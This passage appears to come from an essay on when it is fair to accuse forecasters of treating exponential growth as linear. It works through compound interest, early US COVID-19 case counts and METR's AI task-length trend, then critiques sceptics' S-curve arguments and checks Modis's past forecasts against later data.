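A saver puts £10,000 into an account that guarantees 4 percent a year for 15 years, and expects to have £12,000 after five years, £14,000 after ten and £16,000 at the end. The equal gains show that the saver has calculated simple interest. Because the contract fixes the rate and the period, the correct final amount is £18,009, and the bank's statements would show if this were wrong. It is therefore fair to say that the saver has treated exponential growth as linear, and showing the saver the calculation will correct the mistake. If the rate were guaranteed only for the first year, anyone who made this charge of bias would also have to defend a forecast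 of interest rates.

An official in early March 2020 is a harder example. The United States had 68 confirmed COVID-19 cases on 28 February and 319 on 6 March. Suppose the official expected cases to keep rising by 251 a week.

| Date | Adding 251 a week | Multiplying by 4.7 a week | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 570 | 1,500 | 2,183 |
| 20 March | 821 | 7,000 | 19,367 |
| 27 March | 1,072 | 33,000 | 96,968 |

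Even the exponential forecasts were too low, partly because the country was testing more people. For the first week or two, it would have been fair to appeal to the bias, because each infected person was infecting several others and Italy's confirmed cases had risen from about 20 to more than 4,600 in two weeks. New restrictions could also hardly affect cases among people who had already caught the virus. And the count on 13 March would soon have shown whether the advocate was wrong.

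The same appeal would have failed for a forecast two months ahead, because at that rate cases would by then have outnumbered Americans. The advocate would have needed a view on when growth would slow. The official's reasons matter too. An official who expected testing and isolation to contain the outbreak was probably far too optimistic, but that mistake was about what those measures could do, not about how exponential growth works. The right reply would have been that the country had too few tests to find most of the infected people.

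At METR's latest rate, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Suppose a sceptic expects progress to slow, with only tenfold growth over the next two years. Linear extrapolation would predict much less growth than that. If a quantity has just risen from 1 to 10 in a year, repeating that gain for two more years brings it to 28, less than three times its present level. The sceptic's forecast implies a doubling every 7.2 months, close to the seven months that METR reported in March 2025 for the period since 2019. The sceptic is forecasting exponential growth, but trusts the longer record more than the recent one.

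The two could agree to compare their forecasts with the result after one year. The advocate's rate gives tenfold growth by then and the sceptic's about 3.2-fold, so anything below about 5.6-fold would be closer to the sceptic's forecast. If the sceptic expects a slowdown because companies can't keep multiplying what they spend on training, the advocate should answer with evidence about budgets, chips and more efficient methods. They should also agree beforehand that the dispute is about task length, not its economic effects.

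A different sceptic might say that AI gains a few useful abilities every year and will continue to. This does sound linear, and the advocate could reasonably ask for forecasts at several dates. But the sceptic hasn't said how large a gain each ability is, and might turn out to expect very large changes.

### Sceptics who dismiss every exponential as hype

Sceptics can also explain away forecasts instead of examining them. *More Powerful Than a Locomotive*, a chapter of the book *Future Hype*, calls the idea that technological change is exponential a "high-tech myth". This is a reasonable warning about technology in general, but the long record of exponential growth in computing shows that the idea can't be a myth for every technology.

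Others compare believers in the singularity to religious believers. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* does this, but it also compares Kurzweil's claims with what scientists had achieved, and only that second comparison bears on whether he is right. Modis likewise calls Kurzweil and his followers "more believers than they are scientists", which adds nothing to his criticism of the milestone data. Pointing out a financial motive doesn't show that a forecast is wrong either. The head of an AI company profits when people expect rapid progress, which is a good reason to check the company's figures but not to reject figures that others have confirmed.

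The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a sceptic, admits in *The Singularity Is Far* that his emotions and experiences influence his pessimism, just as Kurzweil's influence his optimism. He therefore asks people to support their beliefs with reasons that others can refute.

The claim that every exponential is really an S-curve fails this test unless it comes with a ceiling or a date. Modis himself fitted S-curves to world population and got very different ceilings depending on the period he used. The curve for the twentieth century levelled off at 9 billion people, while the curve for the last 2,000 years levelled off at 1.75 trillion, although he warned that the second figure was extremely uncertain. Knowing only that population follows an S-curve would therefore help a planner very little.

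Modis also published forecasts that could be proved wrong. In his 2012 chapter, he wrote that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72 percent of the population, would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and would grow from 18 to 33 percent elsewhere within ten years. According to the International Telecommunication Union, more than nine in ten Americans and about two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2022. Outside the United States and the European Union, the share was above 60 percent.

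He expected computer chips to gain at most another factor of eight before reaching their limit. He based this on Intel's processors, but Nvidia's largest graphics chips went from 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, a factor of eleven. The doubling time over that decade was nearly three years, so growth slowed as he predicted but continued past the limit he set.

Modis had written that about a decade of slow growth should come before a new S-curve. That slow growth didn't happen, so he would contradict his own account if he defended the Internet forecast by saying that a new S-curve had begun. That defense would resemble Kurzweil's appeal to successor technologies.
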